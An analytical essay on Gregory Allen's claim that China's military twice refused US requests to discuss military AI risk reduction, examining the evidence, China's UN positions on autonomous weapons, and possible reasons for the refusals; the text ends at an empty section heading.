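# Gregory Allen on the Chinese military's refusal to discuss AI risk

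## What Allen disclosed in 2022 and what Allen argued from it

In May 2022 Gregory C. Allen, who had recently left a senior post at the US Department of Defense (DOD), disclosed that the department had twice asked China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to discuss how to reduce the risks of military artificial intelligence. Both times, Allen wrote, the PLA refused to allow the topic on the agenda. He disclosed this in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a short commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. According to Allen, the US government had never publicly acknowledged the refusals, although they were not secret, since nearly everything American officials tell China through formal channels is unclassified.

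DOD wanted what specialists call an AI risk reduction dialogue, meaning talks to lower the chance that a military AI system's failure or misuse starts or worsens a conflict. Such talks need not limit anyone's weapons. They might lead to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise.

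In September 2019, Allen joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office responsible for bringing AI into use across DOD, as the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, announced in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (2019). Allen later became the JAIC's director of strategy and policy. According to a biography on the website of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, the job covered DOD's AI strategy, its arrangements for AI ethics and governance, and frequent dealings with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. Allen had also made five trips to China in 2018 and 2019 and met Foreign Ministry officials and heads of military AI research organizations there. CSIS (2022) announced Allen's arrival on 14 April 2022, five weeks before the commentary. The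 JAIC has since become part of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Office, as the Center for a New American Security mentions in *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings* (2026).

### From a false alarm to a war

In *China + AI = Military Advantage* (2022), an episode of Jordan Schneider's podcast released four months after the commentary, Allen explained why one military should care whether another's software works. In the transcript published by Schneider and Zhang (2023), he grants that DOD generally wants its own equipment to work and that of militaries outside its alliances to fail, except when a technical failure sets off hostilities nobody intended. He recalls that during the Cold War such failures led people to think they were under attack when they were not.

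In the commentary's modern version of this, a Chinese early-warning system that relies on AI wrongly reports that US forces are launching a surprise attack. China launches what it believes is a retaliatory strike, which starts a war.

An early-warning system sorts signals from radars, satellites and other sensors into threats and everything else. If engineers build it with machine learning, the software derives its sorting rules from examples and tends to do well only when new cases resemble them. In testimony the following year, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Allen (2023) made the general point that training data must closely match operating conditions, and that a military at peace gets few chances to collect such data on an enemy's forces. No one has a large set of data from American surprise attacks on China, so an unusual exercise or an unfamiliar aircraft could set off a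 confident but mistaken alert.

The alert then reaches Chinese commanders, and nothing in Allen's example requires a machine to launch anything by itself. The commanders may have only minutes to judge the warning, and they know that if it is true, they could lose the forces they would need for a reply by waiting. If they believe it, they see a strike as self-defense. The United States, which has not attacked, sees an unprovoked first blow and retaliates. Each government can then sincerely accuse the other of having started the war. A rule that only humans may order a strike would not prevent this, because humans did order it, acting on bad information.

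American safety work cannot affect the early steps of the scenario, because the faulty software is Chinese and Chinese engineers tested it. Every American system in the scenario may have worked perfectly.

The human half of the story has a partial precedent. In September 2021 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, explained why he had telephoned a Chinese counterpart twice during the last months of the first Trump administration. He cited a "significant degree of intelligence" that China was worried about a US attack, according to *China, US in Talks on Military Relations Amid Strained Ties* (2021), a Military.com news report. His remedy was direct contact between the two militaries. AI had no reported part in the episode, but a false alert in those weeks would have reached leaders who were already half prepared to believe it.

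The example is hypothetical, and Allen did not claim that the PLA has such a system in service. AI can also make early warning safer. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the technology, thought that AI should assist with early warning because software that compares several sensors might weed out false detections. It wrote this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report. Whether AI increases or reduces the danger therefore depends on how carefully a military builds and tests the system. Allen complained that the United States knows very little about how the PLA builds or tests its systems.

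### The argument of the commentary

Allen quoted a *Foreign Affairs* article on two dangers that military AI presents to the United States: falling behind its competitors if it moves too slowly, and building accident-prone systems if it moves too fast. Allen credited DOD with serious work on the second danger. It had helped industry make testing tools more widely available, announced ethical principles for AI, revised its safety standards to cover the ways machine learning fails, and funded research on reliability. Even if all this succeeded completely, which Allen called "a bold and incredibly challenging goal", Chinese and Russian systems would be as dangerous as before, and DOD has no command over the people responsible for them and can only talk to them.

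Allen then cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in support of such talks. In Allen's summary, the commission advised DOD to discuss with the Chinese military how AI affects "crisis stability", roughly the chance that a tense standoff stays short of war. The commission's actual recommendation was broader. Washington and Moscow already had a Strategic Security Dialogue, a channel that several agencies used to clear up misunderstandings about nuclear and other strategic matters. The commission wanted to add AI to that channel and create an equivalent with China, including diplomats and security officials as well as soldiers. The Americans would use it to explain how unsafe systems could cause accidental escalation and to argue for rigorous testing. Each side would also describe where it feared that a conventional war might escalate quickly. Over time, this might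 grow into standing talks solely on confidence-building measures for AI weapons.

The commission was hopeful about China's response, but on rather thin grounds. China had resisted this kind of strategic dialogue for nearly a decade, so its reluctance predated the question of AI. The commissioners were encouraged because Chinese experts had recently taken an active part in Track 2 talks on the safety of military AI. Track 2 talks are between scholars, retired officers and other private experts, whereas Track 1 talks are between officials. Allen supports Track 2 meetings, but he warned against this inference in the interview with Schneider, because a Chinese participant's remark does not prove that the Chinese government or military agrees with it. His warning was justified if his account of the two requests is right.

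From there the commentary moves to the disclosure. Prominent Chinese voices had called in public for rules or talks on military AI, so an outsider might suppose that the Pentagon need only ask. Allen reported that it had asked twice and that the PLA had refused twice. (This is the order of the argument and not necessarily of events, since the first request may have come before the commission's report.)

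Allen wanted other countries to know that "China is the one refusing to talk", partly to take away the credit that Allen thought China was earning abroad by calling for dialogue without giving anything up. Allen did not expect publicity to change the PLA's mind, and allowed that perhaps neither the US government nor Chinese scholars could.

### Why Allen wants the PLA at the table

China's diplomats discuss military AI at the United Nations, but because of how the Chinese system is structured, Allen does not regard this as a substitute for talks with the PLA. The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the state. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands it, and the commission's Office for International Military Cooperation handles talks with foreign militaries. The Foreign Ministry is a state body in a separate chain of authority. Its daily work resembles that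 of the US State Department, but it cannot commit the PLA the way American diplomats, backed by the president, can commit the Pentagon. As Allen told Schneider and Zhang's readers, the ministry "does not always speak for the People's Liberation Army".

Allen raised the obvious objection that Xi leads both the party and the state, so the two chains meet at the top. He replied that "experience has shown" direct talks between DOD and the PLA to be irreplaceable. He does not describe that experience in the CSIS commentary, though his argument depends heavily on it.

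A better reply is that Xi can settle a disagreement between the ministry and the army if it reaches Xi, but this does not tell a diplomat in Geneva how the PLA tests a warning system or give the diplomat any power to change the procedure. In the false-alarm example, the practical knowledge that matters is held by the military. The reply is weaker for broad political promises, such as a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, because Xi could make that promise in person and the PLA would have to follow it. Allen's argument therefore holds best for the technical and operational part of an AI dialogue, and it gives no reason to leave the diplomats out.

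### The evidence for the two refusals

The commentary gives few details for such a pointed charge. Allen did not date either request, name the meetings, quote what DOD asked for, or report any reason the PLA gave for declining.

Eleven months later, Allen gave some of the missing details in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He said the second request came at the 2021 Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a recurring meeting between DOD and the PLA. He represented DOD there and gave a presentation on reducing the risk that military AI leads to unintentional engagement or escalation. "The PLA refused to discuss the issue," he testified.

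The U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of U.S. - PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2021) records that the meeting took place by secure video on 28 and 29 September 2021. Michael Chase, the Pentagon official responsible for China, led the American side, and Major General Huang Xueping, deputy director of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation, led the Chinese side. The Pentagon's spokesperson described a frank discussion of "a range of issues". The Chinese Defense Ministry's spokesperson, Wu Qian, mentioned "issues of common concern" and blamed American "provocation and containment" for the poor state of military relations. AI does not come up in the Pentagon's statement or in the remarks by Wu that the Military.com report quotes, but little can be concluded from this because such brief statements leave out most of what happens in two days of talks. They do show that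 the meeting Allen described took place, and that the PLA officers present were responsible for dealing with such requests.

The two versions of the story are a little hard to reconcile, because it is unclear how Allen came to give a presentation on AI if the PLA kept it off the agenda. Probably the Americans raised AI in their own speaking time after the PLA declined to list it, and the Chinese delegation listened without responding. This is a guess, since Allen did not explain the sequence. If so, the PLA heard the American case about AI accidents and refused only to answer it, which is a milder refusal than the commentary alone suggests.

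Much less is known about the first request. Allen placed both requests during a tenure as director that began sometime after September 2019, so the first fell between then and September 2021. An earlier round of the same talks took place in January 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks*, but nothing connects the first request to that round. Allen witnessed the second refusal but does not claim to have been in the room for the first, and may be passing on what colleagues reported.

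Allen has repeated the claim several times, adding detail but not citing a second witness. In the interview with Schneider, Allen described the two refusals by saying "the Chinese always refused that overture". In the testimony, the footnote to the passage on the requests cites only Allen's own commentary.

No US or Chinese official appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the two requests. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the *Foreign Affairs* article and by then a Pentagon official, had a good opportunity to do so in January 2024, when Allen interviewed him at a CSIS event published as *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Allen asked whether talks with China on military AI risks were desirable and likely. Horowitz answered that DOD welcomed more military-to-military exchanges because communication reduces the risk of miscalculation. Allen did not ask about the earlier refusals,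 and Horowitz, who had joined the department only in April 2022, did not mention them.

Pentagon officials have described similar behavior on related subjects. According to the department's annual report on the Chinese military, quoted in The Washington Times (2023), the PLA "largely denied, canceled and ignored" regular meetings and requests for communication during 2022. In December 2024 Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense for the Indo-Pacific, complained of China's "explicit refusal" to discuss its military modernization and of too little strategic discussion of space and cyber risks. Chase, who had led the American side in 2021, also spoke that day. Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024) quotes Chase on cyber activity and keeping channels open, but reports no comment from either official about a request to discuss AI.

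This pattern makes Allen's story easier to believe. Allen also named a particular meeting before a body that reports to Congress, where Chase or others who attended could have contradicted the account. Allen was not a neutral observer, since the PLA had declined to discuss Allen's own presentation and the commentary was in large part meant to assign blame. Even so, the 2021 refusal very likely happened much as Allen tells it, and the earlier one probably did too.

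The further claim that "China is the one refusing to talk" is harder to check. The PLA may have refused to discuss AI because it objected to the subject, or because it disliked the forum, the timing or something attached to the request. It was turning down many kinds of American invitations, so it may have had no special objection to AI. The wording of the requests and the PLA's replies would help to settle this, but neither government has published them.

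## Whether China's public statements contradict the refusal

Allen presented the two refusals as part of a wider gap between what China tells the world about military AI and what it does. His other example was that China had supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each attack, while Chinese companies exported drones that they advertised as having this ability. This charge is the weaker of the two, and Allen had largely answered it himself three years earlier.

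### The statements and their authors

The statement closest to the PLA came from Zhou Bo, a senior colonel. In the *New York Times* in February 2020, he wrote that as China's military caught up with the American one, both sides would "almost certainly need to put more rules in place", including rules on AI. Peking University's seminar notice *Maritime Risk Management and Control* (2017) lists Zhou as a director in the Office for International Military Cooperation, which represented the PLA at the September 2021 talks. He was still a Defense Ministry director in July 2019, according to CGTN's *Interview with Sr. Col. Zhou Bo* (2019).

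China Focus' *China and the US* (2020), a short web commentary, points out that a PLA officer could not have published an article like Zhou's without the Defense Ministry's approval, and infers that it informally reflects the thinking of military leaders. That inference goes a little far, because approving an article for publication does not make it a negotiating position, and Zhou was predicting what would happen when the two militaries were more equal. He did credit "a few modest agreements" and emergency hotlines with keeping the Cold War from becoming a real war, so he was at least sympathetic to the sort of measure DOD had in mind.

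Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was more explicit but had less standing. In a July 2018 speech in Beijing, she called for cooperation to head off the threat from AI. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) is a pair of essays by Fu and John Allen, a retired US Marine general. The two had helped lead three day-long Track 2 meetings on military AI between October 2019 and October 2020. Fu warned that if another country contaminated the data used to train a reconnaissance system, commanders might misjudge the situation and deploy forces by mistake, a scenario similar to Gregory Allen's false alarm. She wanted the two countries to "start official discussions" on international norms. But Fu was by then running a research center at Tsinghua University and could not commit the government, let alone the PLA. John Allen cautioned that the experts'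 points of agreement did not necessarily reflect their governments' views.

China's diplomats state its formal positions, mostly at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive suffering or to strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule. China submitted papers on lethal autonomous weapons there in 2016 and 2018. In December 2021 Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament, presented a broader paper that he described as China's first proposal to regulate military AI (Xinhua, 2021).

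Allen's own account of the Chinese system makes these papers weak evidence of hypocrisy. He treats the Foreign Ministry and the PLA as separate bodies when he argues for direct talks, but as one actor whose words and deeds should match when he complains of a gap between rhetoric and reality. Both descriptions can be partly true, since the diplomats submit their papers in China's name. Still, the officers who refused to discuss AI were not breaking a promise the PLA had made.

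### The proposed ban and the exported drones

Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary that the 2016 and 2018 papers supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. This roughly describes Chinese policy but is less accurate about the papers. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016), China backed a binding protocol on the use of such weapons, modeled on the convention's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. China doubted that these weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and thought they would make wars cheaper and more frequent. It also insisted that governments first agree on a definition, and dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer, as too vague to define the weapons.

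Kania (2018) noticed in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that China left the protocol out of the 2018 paper. The delegation called for a ban a few days later, in a spoken statement on 13 April. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the Chinese delegates said they wanted to prohibit use but not development or production, according to Wareham's (2018) *Report on Activities*. Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

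A government can support a ban on using a weapon while still building it, though the coincidence looks bad. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them, and several did so in case an enemy used them first. China also did not hide its interest in military AI. Its July 2019 defense white paper describes AI-driven or "intelligentized" warfare as "on the horizon" (quoted in Kania 2020).

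Exports are harder to excuse, because a foreign customer buys a weapon to have the option of using it. The blinding-laser protocol also forbids states from transferring the weapons it covers, so a ban closely modeled on it would have outlawed sales of autonomous weapons too. Whether China's conduct contradicted its public statements therefore depends on whether the drones it exported were the kind of weapon it proposed to ban.

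Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram drone made by Ziyan. The company had sold it to the United Arab Emirates and was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Ziyan offered the drone with missiles or machine guns and claimed on its website that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including precision strikes.

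In the 2018 paper, as Kania quotes it, China gave lethal autonomous weapons five characteristics:

- **Lethality.** The weapon can kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Once someone has started the weapon, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
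- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what humans expect.

An armed Blowfish is lethal and may be autonomous in the required sense, but the advertising is poor evidence of that, because "autonomous" could mean that the aircraft finds its own targets or only that it flies itself to a point an operator has chosen. The drone would fall outside the definition if an operator could recall it, or if it could hit one target and spare another, which is the ability Ziyan was selling. Ziyan also did not advertise a drone that expands its own abilities. The Blowfish was therefore an ordinary weapon on China's terms, and selling it did not contradict China's public statements.

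Allen knew this in 2019, when he called the definition "bizarrely narrow" in the CNAS report and thought a ban based on it would be unnecessary and useless. The definition let China get favorable publicity "while avoiding hypocrisy" over its more advanced weapons. He added that governments often lament arms races while taking part in them, so the exports did not prove Chinese officials insincere. In the 2022 commentary, he used the same exports as evidence of a gap between China's words and actions, but did not mention the definition.

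Chinese delegates dispute that China's definition of autonomous weapons is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, quotes a study in which delegates told interviewers that weapons with no human oversight could soon be real, especially in the United States. That may well be true, but absence of oversight is only one of the five characteristics in China's definition. The PLA's own dictionary of military terms, which Kania also quotes, gave a far simpler definition of an "artificial intelligence weapon" in 2011, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Many real products could meet that definition. When Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms maker NORINCO, predicted in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, he almost certainly did not mean machines that nobody could switch off.

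China has since made the test stricter in form. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems, which have all five characteristics, and letting each country regulate "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control and can be suspended at any time. A weapon that nobody can recall, but that distinguishes between targets and never learns, belongs to neither group. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China still required all five characteristics through the 2025 meetings.

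Critics can fairly object that China proposed to ban weapons nobody wants to build. The proposal is therefore nearly worthless as arms control, but China's weapons exports do not violate it.

### UN rules without bilateral talks

The charge about talks depends mostly on the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which the Foreign Ministry published. In it, China asked for human control of weapons, the ability to suspend them at any time, and restraint in using immature technology. China also wanted countries to work toward "a universal international regime" through an open, multilateral process. The paper did not mention military-to-military talks with the United States or anyone else.

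A government can hold this position and decline talks with the Pentagon without contradicting itself. Two militaries meeting in private cannot write universal rules, and other countries might reasonably object if the two strongest settled matters between themselves. The United States, by contrast, preferred bilateral talks to a treaty. Wareham records that in April 2018 it joined France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom in rejecting any negotiation of new law on fully autonomous weapons. Within about three years, DOD had twice asked the PLA for bilateral talks.

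This defense does not fit the talks DOD proposed, which were about unintended escalation rather than a treaty. Less than three months after the PLA declined them in September 2021, China urged countries, "especially major countries", to prevent strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. It also recommended "policy dialogue and exchanges" as a way to prevent security risks. The passage on miscalculation applies to the United States and China as clearly as to almost any pair of major countries, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, cites it as a sign that the two governments share the worry.

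The UN meetings on autonomous weapons are also a poor place to discuss a faulty warning system, which is not a weapon. In its 2022 working paper, China objected to discussions that moved away from lethality, and wrote that autonomy outside the "killing chain", as in reconnaissance drones, raises no humanitarian concerns. Early-warning software would probably be outside the killing chain by the same reasoning. But China also endorsed exchanges between countries on reducing the risks of acceptable autonomous weapons, through case studies, scenario workshops and comparisons of practice. An AI risk reduction dialogue would involve much the same activities.

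Allen's case is stronger here. China's diplomats were recommending that the major powers discuss miscalculation soon after its military officers had declined to do so with the United States, the major power most likely to fight them. "Contradiction" is still too strong a word, because China had not promised bilateral military talks in any of these papers.

### China's choices since 2023

China has since endorsed one of the three non-binding documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain hosted outside the UN. China and the United States both endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" but China did not. Both declined to endorse "Pathways to Action" at A Coruña in February 2026, making it the first REAIM document without either country's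 support, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

The 2026 text was moderate. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) lists human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training among its 20 points. Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed at first, and the list of signatories in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reports delegates saying that strained relations between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitate.

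Li Chijiang, a Foreign Ministry official, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the ministry's summary of his remarks, in which he called for human control, a leading role for the UN and "policy transparency". It also relays the opinion of Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter, that China found the principles vague, feared they would lock in a Western lead, and wanted room to develop its own military AI. That last reason is unrelated to which forum writes the rules.

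China's decision to sign in The Hague would be odd if it simply preferred the UN to smaller groups. It has not been eager to make rules inside the UN either. In November 2025, 156 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution to finish drafting the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against, according to the Lieber Institute analysis. Chinese diplomats say they will support binding rules when conditions are "ripe", by which they mean after everyone has agreed on definitions and scope.

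In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's Defense Ministry, responded publicly to a report that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and invoked *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He insisted that weapons remain under human control and promised to work with other nations through the UN. This was almost word for word the diplomats' position, so it is now harder to excuse the PLA by saying that only the Foreign Ministry holds it. The reported remarks include no offer to discuss any of this with the Pentagon.

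In 2022, Allen described the United States as open and asking to talk, and China as repeating slogans and otherwise staying silent. Both descriptions need revising. China has explained at some length which weapons it would ban, but it has not said how the PLA tests its systems or who can stop a faulty one from entering service. The United States had published more about its safety work and had asked for talks, which still counts in its favor. But it has opposed a binding treaty throughout, and in 2026 it would not endorse even a voluntary list of precautions. The Lieber Institute analysis adds that the other major powers also disclose little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

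## Why the Chinese military might decline to talk

Without a reply from the PLA, anyone explaining the refusals has to infer the reasons, mostly from what Chinese officers, diplomats and scholars have said about hotlines, naval encounters and nuclear weapons.

### Allen's explanation

Allen thought the PLA had little to gain from talks. In his CSIS commentary, he wrote that the United States was already publishing a good deal about how it tries to make military AI safe, and that China was already winning admirers by calling for dialogue. One was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford AI researcher, whose recent book took China's public diplomacy as an encouraging sign. If the PLA talked to DOD, it would have to reveal something about its own systems in return for benefits it mostly had already.

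Suppose, using invented numbers, that the PLA joins the talks only if the added reputation and safety outweigh the harm from disclosure. China already gets 3 points of reputation from calling for dialogue and would get 4 from taking part, so joining adds 1. Joining also adds 2 points of safety, including the value of whatever the PLA learns about American systems. The total gain is 3 points, but disclosure does 4 points of harm, so the PLA declines.

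| Situation (illustration only) | Added reputation | Added safety | Cost of disclosure | PLA's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Allen described it | 1 | 2 | 4 | Decline |
| US openness becomes conditional | 1 | 4 | 4 | Join |
| Refusal becomes publicly costly | 3 | 2 | 4 | Join |

If DOD shared its safety work only with militaries that shared theirs, the PLA could no longer read that work without sharing its own, so it would gain more by joining the talks. If refusing became embarrassing, China's reputation outside the talks might fall from 3 points to 1, so joining would add 3 points. Allen disclosed the refusals to try to create that embarrassment.

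Neither change is easy to make. DOD publishes its principles and testing rules partly for Congress, contractors and allies, who would be worse off if it stopped. Chinese officers would also know less about American systems, which is one of the dangers the talks are meant to reduce.

Publicity has a mixed record of changing China's behavior. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024), Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's top official for the region, credited it with some success. The PLA had greatly reduced its risky interceptions of American aircraft after the Pentagon exposed them, although senior officials had also raised the matter privately. But when the State Department complained in 2024 that China would not continue nuclear talks, the Chinese embassy told Washington to "stop its megaphone diplomacy", according to *China declines to meet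 with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024). Dangerous maneuvers near American planes also make better publicity than a former official's account of a meeting agenda.

Allen explains why the PLA had little to lose by refusing to talk, but he says much less about why disclosure would seriously disadvantage it or whether it would want the added safety.

### Secrecy and the weaker military

The side that is behind may have more to lose from disclosure. Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat who ran the State Department's East Asia bureau, wrote for the Stimson Center that China depends heavily on ambiguity about what its forces can do and how they would respond, above all over Taiwan. In her view, Beijing worries that Washington would take more risks if it knew more. She doubted that Cold War agreements were a good model, because the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal,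 unlike the American and Chinese ones.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese specialists think their country's military AI is weaker than that of the US. *Key Takeaways for "China's Military AI Roadblocks"*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes a review of 59 Chinese-language journal articles by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics. The articles date from 2020 to 2022, when at least the second refusal took place. Many of these writers feared that the PLA lagged behind the US military in AI, and they appeared worried about its testing and technical standards. DOD was therefore asking the PLA to discuss something its own experts thought it did badly.

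Former American officials have since confirmed that Washington would look for such weaknesses. According to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, they argued that AI safety talks offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but a Chinese officer could use it to argue against them.

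A military with poor testing also has the most to learn from talks. Many of the Chinese experts wanted trustworthy AI, and they published their worries in journals that Americans could read. But Allen suspected that the PLA could learn most of what it needed from American publications. If so, it could improve its testing without admitting anything in talks.

### Danger as a deterrent

Some American officials and analysts think the PLA doesn't see added safety as good for it when US forces operate near China, although the illustration assumes it is. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said in 2023 that Chinese officials seemed to regard crisis communications as an excuse for the United States to create more crises. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said this matched what he heard from the Chinese government, which thought guardrails were "good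 for the United States and bad for them". Both remarks appear in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon: China refuses to talk during crises*.

Chinese officials and scholars have said similar things. Haenle's *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021) reports that Tan Kefei, a Defense Ministry spokesperson, said that year that Washington should not ask for a hotline while it kept adding forces in the region. Haenle had also met Chinese scholars who thought that talks about operations would endorse the American presence, and that reducing uncertainty would weaken deterrence. Zhou Bo, the colonel who had predicted rules on AI, complained that Americans wanted China to "ensure their so-called 'security' when they challenge China". David Santoro, who heads the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, quoted this in Asia Times. Santoro added that at the end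 of 2021, within months of the second AI refusal, Chinese participants in talks on maritime safety rejected the idea that more rules would help. They wanted the US military to stop operating inside the first island chain, the line of islands running from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

Chinese opinion on dialogue is not unanimous. Hu Bo of Peking University has proposed a hotline between regional commanders, but he also wrote that a great power in a crisis wants to limit its adversary and keep its own forces free to act. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024) quotes both views. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* (Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow), a set of commentaries on translated Chinese articles, Joel Wuthnow warns that civilian scholars who favor dialogue may not reflect the thinking of senior PLA officers. The warning applies equally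 to civilian scholars who oppose dialogue.

This explanation fits some uses of military AI better than others. The risk of a collision with a Chinese drone ship could discourage the United States from sending its own. A false alarm in China's own warning system offers no such advantage, because it could start a nuclear war that China did not want. Santoro thinks Beijing is confident that it can control a conventional crisis but not a nuclear one. The PLA does talk about accidents and miscalculation when it feels threatened by them. Santoro points out that in late 2020 Chinese officials used military channels to seek reassurance that Trump would not provoke a crisis over Taiwan.

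### The freeze of 2022 and 2023

China has also withheld military contact to punish the United States. Beijing canceled three sets of military talks on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists them as talks between theater commanders, meetings on maritime safety, and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, where Allen had presented the case for an AI dialogue a year earlier. China Daily reported that Wu Qian, the Defense Ministry's spokesperson, called the countermeasures a "necessary warning".

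A dispute over US sanctions on Li Shangfu prolonged the freeze. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and he became China's defense minister in March 2023. That June, China turned down a request from US defense secretary Lloyd Austin to meet Li in Singapore, and its embassy said Washington should first lift its "illegal unilateral sanctions". The Diplomat (2023) described the sanctions as an affront to China's sense of face. A US defense official told Reuters for *China's snub of US military leader highlights escalation risk* that China had by then declined or ignored more than a dozen Pentagon requests to talk since 2021.

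In August 2023, Wu cited the sanctions, American military aid to Taiwan, and US missions in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea as obstacles to high-level military talks. He said the Americans should have "no illusions" that contacts would continue as if nothing had happened, but he also insisted that communication had not stopped. China had just attended a conference of defense chiefs that the United States co-hosted in Fiji. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks in *China spells out 'obstacles' to resuming high-level military talks with the US*.

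China used the same method in November 2024, when its next defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin. This was the first such breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). Michael Chase led the American side at the September 2021 talks and explained the following month that the PLA canceled senior meetings when it judged the "atmosphere" to be wrong, but usually let working-level talks continue. David Finkelstein of CNA, a research organization in Virginia, wrote in 2023 that both China and the United States had long suspended military ties to show displeasure.

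The freeze cannot explain the two refusals Allen described, because both came before it. Relations were already bad in 2021, so the PLA may still have been sending a message. But it attended the September meeting and spent two days discussing other matters. If it had wanted to punish the Pentagon by withholding contact, it would more likely have stayed away than attended and avoided one topic.

### Trust, permission and chips

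Chinese scholars often explain the reluctance by saying that political trust must come first. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas China more often treats trust as "a precondition for cooperation". If two countries deeply distrust each other, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology may look riskier to Beijing than doing nothing. Wuthnow writes that American negotiators like concrete steps while the Chinese prefer to agree on principles, and that proposals from lower levels don't advance without political consensus at the top.

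Only Beijing can say when there is enough trust, so it could use the argument to excuse almost any refusal. But in the same article Xiao recommends limited cooperation without waiting for trust, including exchanges about AI failures and ways to communicate in a crisis.

The refusal may also have had nothing to do with grand strategy. Perhaps the delegation in September 2021 had no instructions on AI, which would have made refusing the safe choice for its members, though no one has reported this. PLA officers hesitate to open a discussion with Americans unless political leaders have explicitly authorized it, according to Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar whom China Brief cites. Victor Cha of CSIS told the Christian Science Monitor for *US-China conundrum* that people in the Chinese system try above all to avoid blame and avoid delivering bad news.

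American restrictions on Chinese technology are another complaint. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) also says China sees export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies as attempts to contain its AI development and deny it a legitimate right to progress. Xiao believes the resulting mistrust has severely narrowed the room for dialogue. Tsinghua CISS, the center where Xiao works, observed in 2026 that Washington was asking to discuss shared AI risks while expanding these restrictions.

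This grievance is real, but it does not explain the original refusals well. Washington had blacklisted some Chinese AI companies by 2019, but it did not impose sweeping controls on advanced chips until October 2022, a year after the second refusal. Chinese diplomats still attended the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and complained about the controls there.

### Whether the reluctance is specific to AI

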